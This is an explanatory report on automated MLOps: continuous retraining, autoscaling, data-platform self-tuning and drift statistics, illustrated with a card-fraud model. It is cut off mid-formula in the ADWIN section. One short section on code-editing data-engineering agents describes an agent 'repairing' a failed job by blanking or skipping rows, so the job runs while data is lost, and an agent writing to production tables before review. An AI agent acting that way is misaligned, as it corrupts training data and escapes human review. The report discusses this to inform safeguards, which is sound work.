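# Self-optimising data pipelines and continuously retrained models: what is automated and where people still review changes

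## What is being automated, and who used to decide it?

A production machine-learning system consists of a trained model that makes predictions for a running service and the software that supplies its data, releases new versions and monitors its performance. Banks use such systems to score card payments for fraud, and shops use them to recommend products. MLOps (machine learning operations) is the engineering practice of building, releasing, monitoring and updating these systems. In the simplest arrangement, people do all of this by hand. A data scientist picks the data, trains a model, reviews the results and passes the model to engineers, who put it into service. Many organisations have automated some of these decisions. Their systems add machines when traffic rises, retrain the model when new data arrive and put the new version into service without human approval.

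*TensorFlow-Serving* (2017) describes how teams at Google could already set up a pipeline that trained a model, compared its answers with those of earlier versions, checked that it did not crash a server, and deployed it.

### A card-fraud model and the system around it

When a customer clicks "purchase", a fraud-detection service has to score how likely the payment is to be fraudulent before it goes through. Stripe's *How we built it* describes the payment company's service, Radar, which evaluates more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment in under 100 milliseconds. Only about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so a model that approved every payment would be right 99.9% of the time but catch no fraud.

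A small version might need four inputs, called features: the amount, the country, the kind of shop and the time since the card's last use. The data pipeline is the chain of automatic steps that collects past payments, removes duplicates, converts currencies and computes those features. It also attaches a label to each payment that records whether it was fraud. Some labels come from fraud investigators, while others come much later from chargebacks, which are refunds made after a customer disputes a payment.

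In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores fit the labelled payments, and the team then tests the model on payments it held back. The code, data selection, objective and settings that produce a model make up its training recipe. The finished version goes into a model registry, which records where each version came from and whether it is approved for use. *ChequeMark* (2026), a design for detecting fraud in businesses' after-hours deposits, proposes registry entries with a version number, training date, settings, test results and a status of shadow, production or retired. A model in shadow deployment runs on live requests, but the service ignores its answers. Serving is the software that takes in each payment and returns the score. Monitoring logs the requests and scores and compares them with what the team expected. Once the labels arrive, it also checks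 the scores against them.

Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, analysed 3,000 pipelines at Google that had trained over 450,000 models in about four months. Training used less than a third of the computing, while analysing and checking the data and the models used about 35%.

### Why models decay, and what retraining can repair

A model reflects the data available when the team trained it, and conditions change afterwards. Engineers call this change drift and distinguish two kinds. Data drift is a change in P(X), how often each kind of input X occurs. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the probability of each correct answer Y given the input. In fraud detection, a rise in large payments in December is only data drift if a large payment is no more suspicious than it was in June. Concept drift occurs if thieves start testing stolen cards with tiny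 purchases, so that a tiny payment that used to be harmless becomes a warning sign.

In card fraud, shoppers change their habits and fraudsters change their techniques, as *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) points out. Fraudsters also react to the detection model. According to *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), they gradually do more of what goes undetected and less of what fails.

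Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, distinguish drift from data corruption, in which an upstream fault alters the inputs the system observes. If the currency converter breaks and amounts in yen arrive as dollars, the inputs change sharply, but the relation the model should learn stays the same. Retraining on those payments would teach the model the fault.

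These distinctions matter because easily seen drift is a poor guide to whether a model has got worse. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) examined a public fraud dataset of 590,000 transactions and found that 190 of its 428 features had shifted by the second half of the data, but the model's performance did not consistently fall. Models can also get worse when the data contains no abrupt changes. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) trained four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets chosen for having no such changes (weather, hospital delays, flight delays, share prices), then tested the models as they aged. Quality fell with age in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then began to fail, while a plain linear regression stayed accurate throughout. None of these datasets concerned fraud,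 and the 91% figure does not show how badly each pair decayed, but the results suggest that a model can't be relied on to stay accurate unattended.

The usual remedy is retraining, which repeats the same training process on newer data. It helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), the F1 score of a fraud model that nobody updated fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over successive periods, while the best retrained version scored 0.22 in the last period. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of fraud a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

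Continuous training is automatic retraining that produces a new model version each time. The rule that starts a run, called a trigger, may be a calendar date or a signal such as a fall in accuracy; *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) notes that teams often rely on fixed schedules or fixed drift thresholds. Despite the name, the training happens in separate runs. In an example from *Continuous Training in Machine Learning*, a page by the data-platform vendor Snowflake, the pipeline sits idle for a week, starts on Monday night and has a candidate model ready some hours later. In online learning, the model does change all the time, in small steps as new examples arrive, with no natural stopping point for review. Continuous training is much easier to review because it produces a distinct version that someone can test, compare and refuse.

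Online learning can also make the timing of retraining almost irrelevant. When Dasari let the model update on every example, none of 54 comparisons between retraining policies showed a practically important difference. But he used a simple linear model that received the correct label immediately. Labels take several days in card fraud and months to years in insurance claims, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), so the result does not transfer directly to either.

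Both methods leave the recipe unchanged. Finextra's *Stripe boosts fraud prevention with Radar 2.0* announced that Radar would train and evaluate new models every night, which repeats the recipe. Stripe's engineers make changes that nightly retraining cannot. In mid-2022 they removed the decision-tree model that Radar had combined with a neural network, because it slowed down training and ruled out newer techniques. Removing it without other changes would have lowered recall, the share of fraud that the model catches, by 1.5%, so they redesigned the network to make up the loss and cut training time by over 85%. They also develop new features by studying past attacks and meeting every week to discuss new fraud trends.

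An automated pipeline can also keep running after its procedures have gone out of date. *Practitioners guide to MLOps*, a Google white paper (Salama, Kazmierczak and Schut, 2021), warns that automated runs are unattended, and that the data can change until the procedures are no longer the best ones, or no longer valid.

### Google Cloud's three levels

Google Cloud's *MLOps* guide, last reviewed in August 2024 and aimed mainly at predictive models, ranks organisations by how much of this work they have automated.

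At level 0 every step is manual. Data scientists work in notebooks (interactive documents that mix code and results) and hand a finished model to engineers. A new version goes out a couple of times a year, and nobody actively tracks how the model performs after release.

At level 1, engineers deploy the whole training pipeline instead of a finished model, and a trigger starts it. Before training, an automated gate (a test with a fixed pass mark) checks the new data. If columns are missing or hold unexpected values, the run stops and the data science team investigates. After training, another gate compares the new model with the current one. A model that passes typically serves a small share of live traffic first, in a canary release, and then takes over the rest. The guide describes this model deployment as automated. Deploying the pipeline is still manual, with people testing the code by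 hand and passing it to an IT team.

Level 2 automates the delivery of the pipeline itself through continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD), the automatic building, testing and release of code. When a data scientist adds a feature, software builds and tests the changed pipeline.

Even here, Google Cloud leaves several steps to people. Data scientists still analyse the data by hand before a new round of experiments, and model analysis is also manual. A changed pipeline moves to the test environment automatically, but reviewers must approve the code before it moves to pre-production, the last test stage before live use. After several successful runs there, a person deploys it to production.

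"Model analysis" probably refers to the experiments that produce a new recipe. It could also mean that a person studies every retrained model, but that fits badly with the rest of the guide, which has models checked and deployed automatically from level 1 upwards. If the first reading is right, people review the pipeline and no longer review each model from level 1, well below the top of the scale. For example, a fraud team could approve one pipeline in March and receive a new model every night until June without anyone reading any of the models' results.

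Much of the appeal of automation comes from the number of updates. In Xin and colleagues' sample, pipelines updated their models seven times a day on average, although most trained about one model a day and a few very busy ones raised the mean. Just over 1% made more than 100 updates a day, or at least one about every 14 minutes, which is too often for a person to review each one. Only about one retraining in four led to a deployment. Some of the others stopped because the new model was no better than the old one or failed a check, or because the system limits how often it releases. Only about half of the pipelines contained the standard checks on data and models. A missing check matters more when no person reviews the update, though the other teams may have had checks elsewhere, and the data are from one company some years ago.

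Many teams stop short of automatic release. Salama and colleagues put a model review and approval step between registry and deployment, and they say that most training pipelines end at the registry, partly because different teams often own training and deployment. Practitioners' published advice leans towards automatic release. *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment* (Amou Najafabadi, Haug and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 103 web sources and found 53 that recommend mature CI/CD, nine that recommend automatic rollback (a return to the earlier version if the new one does worse) and six that recommend human approval before production. Six is very few, even though a source that does not mention approval is not necessarily against it. The search terms included "CI/CD", which must have raised the first number.

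### Who decides what

The table compares the decisions in a model's life across the three levels. Google Cloud does not assign all of these decisions, so the rows on capacity and the objective draw on Salama and colleagues, and some entries for level 0 and pipeline settings are inferences from how each level works.

| Decision | Level 0: manual | Level 1: automated training pipeline | Level 2: automated delivery of the pipeline |
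|---|---|---|---|
| Machine capacity | Engineers, or an autoscaling rule within limits they set | Same | Same |
| Pipeline settings | Data scientist, at each run | Engineers, when they deploy the pipeline; software may tune the model's settings during a run | As level 1, with automatic tests of each change |
| Accepting data | Data scientist | Automated gate; the team investigates if it stops the run | As level 1 |
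| Starting a retraining run | Data scientist | Trigger, or a person on demand | As level 1 |
| Accepting the new model | Data scientist | Automated gate | As level 1 |
| Releasing it | Engineers, usually after a live trial | Pipeline, after a canary release or other live trial | As level 1 |
| Rolling it back | Engineers | Engineers after an alert, or an automatic rule | As level 1 |
| Changing the recipe | Data scientists | Data scientists write the change; people test and deploy it by hand | Data scientists write it, software tests it, reviewers approve the code, a person deploys it |
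| Changing the objective | People | People | People |

Nearly all the change happens between levels 0 and 1, when software takes over decisions about data, retraining, acceptance and release together. Level 2 mainly changes how a new recipe reaches production.

People still make the decision in the last row. Salama and colleagues describe experiments as starting only after someone has defined the task, how to measure its effect on the business and which metric to use. A card company, for example, wants to lose less money without turning away honest customers, but the gate checks a model's score on old labelled payments. That score is a proxy metric, a quick measurement that stands in for the result the company wants. If a better score stops meaning lower losses, the gate will keep passing models, so someone has to notice the mismatch.

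The table also omits an informal check that nobody listed as a decision. A practitioner who retrains a model by hand will probably look at some of the training data, as Snowflake observes, and may spot a column full of zeros that no test covers. Automating the run removes this check. This is presumably one reason O'Reilly's *Continuous ML* warns that continuous updating "raises the stakes for automated verification".

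### Three meanings of "automated"

In this report, human review requires a person who examines the evidence for a change and has the power to stop it. Systems called "automated" differ widely in how much of this review they keep.

Some systems recommend retraining but leave the decision to people. In the *ChequeMark* design, which its developers have not yet deployed, monitoring raises an alert when a 30-day average of the model's accuracy score drops more than 5% below its baseline, or when a statistical test finds that an important input has shifted. The retraining pipeline runs only after the relevant stakeholders approve, and the old model stays in use until then.

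Other systems act unless someone stops them. Salama and colleagues describe releases that move users to the new model in stages while the old one keeps running. If the team is notified at each stage and can halt the process, it has a veto. Both this arrangement and one that requires approval have a "human in the loop" on paper, but if reviewers are absent or too busy to respond, the new model takes over here, whereas a system that requires approval would keep the old one.

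A system acts alone when the gates and the live trial determine whether a change is accepted, and people find out afterwards from a log or an alarm. At Level 1, a system may do this for every retrained model.

A single system can mix these arrangements. The system Sadeghian and colleagues propose retrains its model automatically if a detector reports drift, enough labels have arrived and the current model has measurably worsened. It tests each new version in a two-stage canary release and automatically restores the old version if the new one fails. If there are signs of drift but the other conditions are not met, it keeps the old model and alerts an operator. People therefore receive the cases with the weakest evidence, which seems sensible. The experiments did not test how well people would handle those cases, because no one responded to the alerts and each was counted as a fixed cost, by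 default 5% of the cost of a retraining.

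## How do data platforms scale and tune themselves?

The most routine decision in a production system is how many machines to run. Card payments rise at lunchtime and fall at night, so a fixed number of machines is either too small for the peak or partly idle for much of the day. An autoscaler is a program that changes the number automatically. It measures the load, compares it with a target, adds or removes machines as needed, and repeats. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. A thermostat works the same way, with a person setting the temperature and the device switching the heating on and off.

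### Scaling on measured load

Kubernetes is open-source software that runs programs on a cluster of machines. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* describes an autoscaler that changes the number of identical copies, or workers, of a program. By default it runs once every 15 seconds. It averages a measurement such as processor use across the workers and applies one rule:

new workers = current workers × measured load ÷ target load, rounded up

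Suppose a fraud-scoring service has 4 workers at 90% processor use, and the team's target is 60%. The rule gives 4 × 90 ÷ 60 = 6 workers, so the autoscaler starts two more. If the same traffic spreads evenly over all six, each runs at 60%.

The rule works only if the measurement reflects what is slowing the service. If every worker is waiting for the same slow database, processor use stays low and the autoscaler adds no workers, even though customers are waiting. According to the Kubernetes documentation, one component of a worker can also be overloaded while the worker's total use still looks acceptable.

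Traffic also fluctuates between measurements. An autoscaler that followed every change would keep adding and removing workers, which engineers call oscillation or flapping, and new workers are of little use until they have started up. Kubernetes therefore keeps the number of workers the same if the measured load is within 10% of the target. Four workers at 65% stay at four, even though the rule alone would give five. When removing workers, the autoscaler goes no lower than the highest number it has recommended in the past five minutes. This is a form of cool-down period, a delay that keeps changes from following each other too closely. Adding workers has no such delay, and by default the autoscaler can double their number every 15 seconds, or add four if that is more.

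The autoscaler also makes smaller changes when measurements are missing. It treats a worker without data as running exactly at the target when it is about to remove workers, and as idle when it is about to add them. A team can also supply several measurements, in which case the autoscaler uses the one that results in the most workers. If one of them is unavailable, it can still add workers but won't remove any.

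Autoscaling does not protect a team from paying for useless traffic. If a faulty app sends every request ten times, the autoscaler will add machines to handle the duplicates. The main safeguard is a maximum number of workers, which a person sets in advance. At, say, $0.50 per worker per hour, a maximum of 20 limits the cost of the workers to $240 a day. Once the service reaches the maximum, it slows down, and someone has to decide whether the extra traffic is worth paying for. A team that sets a spending cap must also choose whether the system sends an alert or stops work when the budget runs out. Stopping work can affect the model, because a data pipeline that stops at 6 p.m. leaves the evening's payments out of the training data.

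### Scaling a stream of records

The pipeline that computes a fraud model's features may run as a streaming job, which processes payments as they arrive. The job is a chain of steps called operators, such as removing duplicates or converting currencies, and each operator can run as several parallel instances.

Processor use is a poor guide to how many instances each operator needs. When one operator falls behind, the system slows the operators that feed it (called backpressure), and the ones after it run short of work. Most of the chain can then look idle, even though it would be busy once the bottleneck cleared.

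Kalavri, Liagouris and colleagues (2018), in *Three steps is all you need*, proposed an autoscaler called DS2 that corrects for this waiting. It counts only an instance's useful time, the time spent reading, processing and writing records. The instance's true rate is the number of records it processed divided by that useful time. An instance that handled 1,000 payments in a second but spent half the second waiting has a true rate of 2,000 a second. The number of instances an operator needs is then:

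instances = incoming records per second ÷ true rate of one instance, rounded up

If 9,000 payments arrive each second and one instance can handle 2,000, the operator needs 4.5 instances, so DS2 assigns five.

DS2 sizes the next operator in the chain for the number of records it will receive once the first operator keeps up, rather than the number it receives now. Suppose one payment in three goes on to a slower check that handles 500 a second per instance. That check will receive 3,000 a second and needs six instances. DS2 works through the whole chain like this and rescales every operator at once. An autoscaler that can only find the current bottleneck has to rescale one operator, wait, find the next bottleneck and repeat.

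Kalavri and colleagues compared DS2 with Dhalion, an autoscaler of this second type, on a job that split a million sentences a minute into words and counted them. Dhalion made six changes over 2,000 seconds and ended with 22 instances for splitting and 30 for counting. After a minute of measurements, DS2 made one change, to 10 instances for splitting and 20 for counting, the fewest that could handle the load. This was an easy case for the formula because the load was constant and the researchers had fixed the speed of each instance. In their other experiments, DS2 needed up to three changes.

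DS2 also assumes that records are spread evenly across instances. When the researchers sent a disproportionate share to some instances, DS2 chose the number of instances that would have been right for an even spread, and the job missed its target speed. This could happen in card fraud detection if a pipeline divided payments by shop and sent all of a very large retailer's payments to one instance. Adding instances would not help, because that retailer's payments would still all go to one of them.

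Changing the scale of a streaming job can also interrupt it. In the DS2 experiments, Apache Flink, a widely used open-source stream processor, saved a snapshot of the job, stopped it and restarted it with the new number of instances. Records pile up in the meantime, so Flink's *Autoscaler*, which builds on DS2, allows for the time needed to catch up. Its sample settings assume a two-minute restart and five minutes to clear the backlog. At 9,000 payments a second, 1.08 million payments build up during the restart. Clearing them in five minutes means processing 3,600 a second on top of the normal traffic, so the job needs seven instances instead of five.

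Because restarts are disruptive, autoscalers for streams wait longer before they act. For Apache Flink, the suggested window for averaging measurements is 3 to 60 minutes, and the autoscaler can ignore measurements for a set time after a restart. It also has a mode that collects and evaluates measurements without changing anything, so a team can observe it before relying on it. The autoscaler is off by default, according to *Autoscaler configurations*, a page by the data-platform vendor Cloudera.

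Autoscalers have performed worse in independent tests than in the original ones. *Evaluating Stream Processing Autoscalers* (Siachamis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2024) tested DS2, Dhalion and two adaptations of the Kubernetes rule on Flink under rising, falling and irregular loads. For simple operations that treat each record separately, the Kubernetes rule based on processor use did best, although it was not designed for streams. None of the four performed well on complex operations under rapidly changing load. DS2 followed the traffic closely with few machines, but it ignored the backlog from its own restarts, so delays stayed high. In one test it found a stable setting and then began to oscillate again. In another, an operator produced output only at the end of each time window, and DS2 added machines during the quiet periods because it treated the missing output as a sign of insufficient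 capacity.

The version of DS2 that Siachamis and colleagues tested did not have the catch-up allowance in Flink's current autoscaler. That allowance addresses the main fault they found, but they did not test whether it is enough.

### What Netflix saved

Netflix has used both approaches. InfoQ's *Netflix Moves Toward Open Source Flink Autoscaler for 30,000+ Streaming Jobs* (2026) describes an autoscaler Netflix built around 2019. It measured processor use, network use and backlog for a whole cluster, then changed the total number of machines. Netflix reports that this cut resource use by 25% to 45% across thousands of pipelines. But it scaled every operator in a job together, which worked poorly for large jobs whose branches had very different workloads.

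Netflix is now moving to the Flink autoscaler, which calculates the number of instances for each operator. A separate service runs each job's scaling decisions in an isolated workflow. Netflix also changed how the autoscaler collects measurements so that it could handle jobs with up to 3,000 parallel tasks. One team cut its annual computing bill for Flink by 58%, or about $1.1 million.

Netflix reported these figures itself, and the 58% comes from a single team, whose jobs may have been unusually wasteful. InfoQ does not report an overall saving for the 30,000 jobs. The older system's figure of 25% to 45% covers far more pipelines, so it is probably the better guide to what a large company can expect from autoscaling.

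People still set the autoscaler's utilisation target, which affects every job, but no reviewer approves each change in the number of instances. Netflix aims to keep operators busy 45% of the time, while Flink's default is 70%. For the job with 9,000 payments a second, a 70% target requires seven instances and a 45% target requires ten. Netflix accepts the idle capacity so that its largest jobs need rescaling less often.

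### Tuning storage and queries

Data platforms also reorganise stored data. A pipeline that writes a new file every minute produces 1,440 small files a day, and a query over that day has to open all of them. Compaction rewrites them as a few large files. Clustering stores similar rows together, so a query about payments in Portugal can skip most files. Platforms also collect statistics that help the software choose a fast way to run a query, such as the number of rows in a table and the range of values in a column.

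Databricks, which sells a platform for storing and processing data, does much of this by default. According to Databricks' *Predictive optimization for Unity Catalog managed tables*, the platform finds the tables that would benefit, then compacts their files, collects statistics and deletes data files the tables no longer use. The customer pays for the computing. An administrator can switch the feature off for the whole account or for a single table, and a log records each operation and its cost.

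Databricks' *Automatic upgrades* describes how the platform also turns on new table features, such as hidden row identifiers that help track changes, without asking the customer. Before it upgrades an existing table, it checks for 50 or 100 days that only compatible software has been using that table. Customers can remove a feature from an individual table, but they can't turn off automatic upgrades. The table's history records each upgrade with a string of characters in place of a user's name. Since May 2026, Databricks has also been gradually rolling out automatic clustering for new tables through these upgrades.

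Snowflake is more cautious about clustering. With its *Automatic Clustering*, a user first chooses the columns by which to sort a table, and the platform then maintains the order. Snowflake can also estimate the cost in advance. An example in its documentation gives up to 98.2 credits (the platform's billing units) for the initial sorting and 10 a day after that, so the total cost of maintenance exceeds the initial cost within ten days. The estimate is based on past changes to the table and can be wrong if later changes follow a different pattern.

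Other Snowflake features don't require that decision. When queries repeatedly read data they could have skipped, the platform builds hidden structures, similar to a book's index, that help queries skip that data. Snowflake enables this by default on its newer types of warehouse, its term for the computing resources that run queries.

| Feature | What happens by default | What a user can or must decide |
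|---|---|---|
| Predictive optimization (Databricks) | The platform compacts files, collects statistics and deletes unused files | Whether to switch it off; how long to keep unused files |
| Automatic upgrades (Databricks) | The platform turns on new table features after a compatibility check | Whether to remove a feature from a particular table |
| Automatic Clustering (Snowflake) | Nothing, until a user chooses the columns | Which columns to use; when to suspend it |
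| Optima Indexing (Snowflake) | The platform builds hidden indexes on newer warehouses | Whether to use a warehouse that supports it |
| Adaptive Compute (Snowflake) | Nothing, until a user creates or converts a warehouse | Whether to let the platform size the computing for each query |

Platforms can also tune how a job runs. In configuration search, an engineer runs a job with several combinations of settings, such as memory and the number of parallel tasks, and keeps the fastest one that doesn't fail. If a job runs every day, a platform can learn from its past runs instead of running separate trials. Snowflake's *2026 Performance improvements* (2026) describes a feature called Optima Planning, generally available since May 2026, that learns from earlier runs of recurring queries and changes how later ones run. Snowflake (2026) reports speedups of up to 500 times, but this is the vendor's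 own figure for its best case and is weak evidence of the speedup for a typical query.

Databricks describes a method in which the software makes a plan from its statistics, then revises it during the same run once it has measured the actual amount of data. For instance, if it estimated a million matching payments and found a thousand, it could switch to a faster way of combining them with the table of shops.

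### Why these changes seldom need approval

Adding workers or merging files should not change a pipeline's results. A payment should get the same fraud score whether four workers or six handle the traffic, and a query should return the same rows from one large file as from 1,440 small ones. If an autoscaler adds too few workers, delays rise within minutes and it adds more in the next cycle, and it can remove any extra workers. A reviewer would have little to examine, and the traffic would have changed by the time they had studied the figures.

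The useful test for automatic tuning is whether an action changes the output. If it doesn't, the worst likely results are a slow service and a large bill, both easy to measure. The case for skipping approval also depends on the effect appearing quickly and being reversible, and some of the features above don't fully meet those conditions.

By default, Databricks deletes a table's data files seven days after the table stops using them. This doesn't change the results of queries on the current data. But a team that wants to see the exact data it used to train a model three weeks ago may find that the files are gone, unless it saved a copy or set a longer retention period beforehand. This is a problem for a fraud model, because a dispute about one of its decisions can arise long after training.

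Automatic upgrades can be awkward to undo. One method in Databricks restores a table to a version from before the upgrade, but this also restores the old data, so a table of payments would lose any added since. Removing only the feature that the upgrade added keeps the newer data, but Databricks has no way to do this for every table at once, so a company with thousands of tables would have to write a script.

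The compatibility check can also miss programs that run rarely. Its 100-day window is long enough to include a quarterly report, but an audit program that runs every January could easily fall outside it, so an upgrade might go ahead in July and cause a failure six months later. This is an inference from how the check works, not a reported incident. Teams can guard against it by running such programs more often on a test copy.

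Changes that only move data around can occasionally alter a query's result. If a query selects 100,000 payments without specifying an order, the database may return whichever rows it reaches first, and compaction or clustering can change which rows those are. A training set built from that query would then contain different examples, even though nobody had edited the query or the data. Specifying the order or saving the list of selected payments with the model solves this problem.

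### Automatic changes to the data

Some automatic actions change the output by design. When a streaming job can't keep up, it can drop some of its records, which is called load shedding. Kalavri and colleagues point out that when a spike is too short for an autoscaler to follow, load shedding or holding records in a queue gives steadier results than repeated rescaling. However, load shedding loses data and queueing adds delay. Losing 2% of the records may not matter for a dashboard of website visits, but the missing payments could be important for a fraud model, especially if the spike was itself an attack with stolen cards.

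Sampling, which keeps only part of the data to save time, has a similar effect. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a million payments contain about 1,000 frauds, and a random 10% sample leaves the model about 100 to learn from. A pipeline could keep all the frauds and only 10% of the honest payments, but fraud would then make up about 1% of the training data instead of 0.1%. The model would overestimate the risk of every payment unless someone corrected for the difference. A platform that started sampling on its own to cut costs would therefore be changing how the model is trained, even if the setting was labelled a performance option.

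Streaming jobs also need a cut-off for late records. A job that counts a card's purchases between 2 p.m. and 3 p.m. might stop waiting for records at 3.05. If a shop's connection fails and its payments arrive at 3.10, the count is too low. An earlier cut-off gives faster answers but misses more payments. If the job applies the cut-off by the clock, a two-minute restart for rescaling can make more payments miss it, so changing the number of machines can change the count that the model uses as a feature.

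Automatic schema changes alter a table's columns. If the payments team renames "amount" to "amount_eur", a pipeline that adapts automatically might add the new column and fill the old one with blanks. The job would finish without an error, but the fraud model would lose one of its most useful inputs. A pipeline that stopped and reported the change would be less convenient but much safer. Checks on the incoming data can catch a blank column if somebody has written a check for it.

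Instead of approving every dropped record, a person can decide in advance how much data a job may lose and have the job raise an alarm at that limit. This works for load shedding and late records because both are easy to count. A renamed column is rarer and its meaning is harder for software to judge, so it makes more sense to have a person review each one.

### Agents that edit pipeline code

A data-engineering agent is a language model with tools that let it read a pipeline's error messages, change the pipeline's code and run it again. It can make a much wider range of changes than an autoscaler. With permission to edit code, it might replace a slow calculation with a faster one that gives identical results, which is ordinary tuning, but it might also use that permission to change which payments count as duplicates.

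Repairs are risky because the obvious sign of success, that the job runs again, doesn't show whether the data is right. Suppose a job fails because some payment amounts arrive as text with a comma, such as "1,200". An agent could correctly convert them to numbers, replace any value the program can't read with a blank, or skip those rows. All three edits clear the error, but the last two remove information, mostly about payments of 1,000 or more.

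A team can apply the output test by running the old and new code on the same data and comparing the results row by row. If they match, the change resembles compaction, and there is a reasonable case for accepting it automatically. If they differ, a person should look at the rows that changed. For a repair, the old code produces nothing on the day it failed, so the comparison has to use earlier days. That shows whether the agent has broken anything that used to work, but someone who knows what the column means still needs to check at least a few of the new amounts, since there are no earlier results to compare them with.

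What an agent may do without confirmation matters more than how it describes its task. If it can only propose edits, the old code stays in place until a reviewer accepts the new version. An agent that can write to the production tables may have changed the next training set before anyone reads its summary. Restricting it to a copy of the data gives the team time to compare its changes with the original, and costs little more than the storage.

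## How does a system decide when to retrain a model?

Retraining is meant to change a model's answers, so the argument for letting software choose the number of machines doesn't apply. Even so, from level 1 upwards, software normally decides when to start a run. If its trigger fires too rarely, an outdated model stays in service. A trigger that fires too often wastes money on unnecessary runs and gives customers more new versions, any of which could be worse than the last.

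Google Cloud lists four automatic triggers for retraining a model: a schedule, the arrival of new data, a drop in measured performance, and a marked change in the distribution of the inputs. A person can also start a run by hand.

A schedule might start a retraining run every Monday night. It needs no tuning beyond the interval, and everyone knows when a new version is due. But it retrains the model even in weeks when nothing has changed, and it can take up to a week to respond to a sudden change.

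A pipeline can also retrain a model after a set number of new examples arrive. The one in Google Cloud's *Build a pipeline for continuous model training* runs on a schedule or when new data enter the dataset. A fraud team might wait for 100,000 newly labelled payments, which would contain about 100 frauds at a rate of one in 1,000. It would retrain more often in December than in February because people make more payments in December, whether or not fraud had changed. A file delivered twice would also make the next run start sooner unless the pipeline removed duplicates before counting.

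A performance trigger responds to the model's actual mistakes, but it needs labels, and many of them when the events are rare. A sample of 10,000 payments contains only about ten frauds, so a single missed fraud lowers measured recall by about ten percentage points, and a trigger based on that figure would fire largely at random.

Drift statistics avoid the need for labels by comparing the inputs alone.

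### Measuring drift in the inputs

The population stability index (PSI) is the usual drift statistic in banking. An analyst sorts an input into bins and compares each bin's share of the records in the old data, q, with its share in the new data, p:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

The sum runs over all the bins, and ln is the natural logarithm. A PSI of zero means the shares are identical. Suppose 50% of payments used to be under $20, 30% were between $20 and $100, and 20% were larger. The shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%.

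| Payment amount | Old share (q) | New share (p) | (p − q) ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 × ln 0.8 = 0.022 |
| $20 to $100 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Over $100 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 × ln 1.5 = 0.041 |
| PSI | | | 0.063 |

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give the common rule of thumb: below 0.1 there is no substantial change, from 0.1 to 0.25 the change is small, and anything higher is substantial. By that rule nothing much has happened here, although large payments have become half as common again. The upper level also varies between sources, with *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, putting it at 0.2. The difference can matter. If large payments doubled to 40% and small ones fell to 30%, the PSI would be 0.24, which is an alarm under one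 convention and not under the other.

Fixed levels also don't adjust for sample size. If an input has ten equal bins and its distribution hasn't changed, 100 new records will still give a PSI above 0.1 about one time in three. With 100,000 records, it will almost never exceed 0.001 by chance. If a bin was empty in the old data but now has records, for example because payments have started to arrive from a new country, the formula gives infinity.

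The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test has the opposite problem with large samples, where it flags differences too small to matter. It needs no bins. For every possible amount, it compares the share of payments at or below that amount in the two samples. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares, and the p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. For two samples of n records each, the gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). That threshold is six percentage points with 1,000 records per sample, but only 0.19 points with a million, a difference that would hardly affect any model. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank's share of male customers moves from 50% to 50.5% in a sample of 100,000. The p-value is 0.15%, well below any usual cut-off, though they expect most practitioners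 to regard the input as stable.

They propose measuring effect size instead. Their version divides the change in each bin's share by that share's natural spread and takes a weighted average, so the number of records drops out. They suggest 0.1 as the alarm level. Applied to the shift in payment amounts above, the three measures disagree:

| Measure | Result | Alarm level | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
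| PSI | 0.063 | 0.1 | No |
| KS test, a million payments per sample | A gap of at least 10 points | 0.19 points | Yes |
| Effect size | 0.15 | 0.1 | Yes |

None of the three shows whether the fraud model has become less accurate. An input can shift for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and runs credit checks on everybody for marketing, every customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier, though nobody's risk has changed. Monitoring the model's average score instead can miss real changes, because one input may push scores up while another pushes them down.

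Dasari used the KS test, with a cut-off of p < 0.001, to find the 190 shifted features in his fraud data, where drift did not consistently hurt the model. Chance alone would make fewer than one of the 428 features fail the test, so the shifts were probably real. But if he ran the test on all 590,000 transactions, a gap of about half a percentage point between a feature's cumulative distributions would have counted as a shift. A trigger that retrained the model whenever any feature failed this test would have fired constantly.

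Some systems combine several measures. Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna (2025), in *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining*, add up the KS gap, the PSI, two other measures of distance between distributions and the changes in accuracy and F1, each multiplied by a weight. The system retrains if the total passes a threshold. On seven anomaly-detection datasets, it matched a fixed schedule's accuracy of 0.75 with an average of 1.4 retrainings instead of three, which is encouraging, but the test was small. The formula counts the same shift at least twice, because one of the other two measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the PSI is the sum of that divergence in both directions. It also uses the absolute change in accuracy, so an improvement pushes the system towards retraining as much as a decline does. People also have to choose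 six weights and a threshold, while a plain PSI rule needs only a threshold.

### How ADWIN detects a change

Both the PSI and the KS test require someone to decide which old data to compare with which new data. A comparison of this week with last week can miss a slow change, while one that covers a whole year takes a long time to register a sudden one. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed a method called ADWIN that adjusts the period automatically. In retraining it usually monitors the model's errors, and works as follows:

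1. Add the latest result to a window of recent results, recording 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.
2. Split the window into an older part and a newer part, trying every possible split, and calculate the error rate in each part.
3. If the two rates differ by more than a bound ε for any split, report a change, drop the oldest results and check again.
4. If no split exceeds its bound, keep everything and let the window grow.

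For an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁, the bound is:

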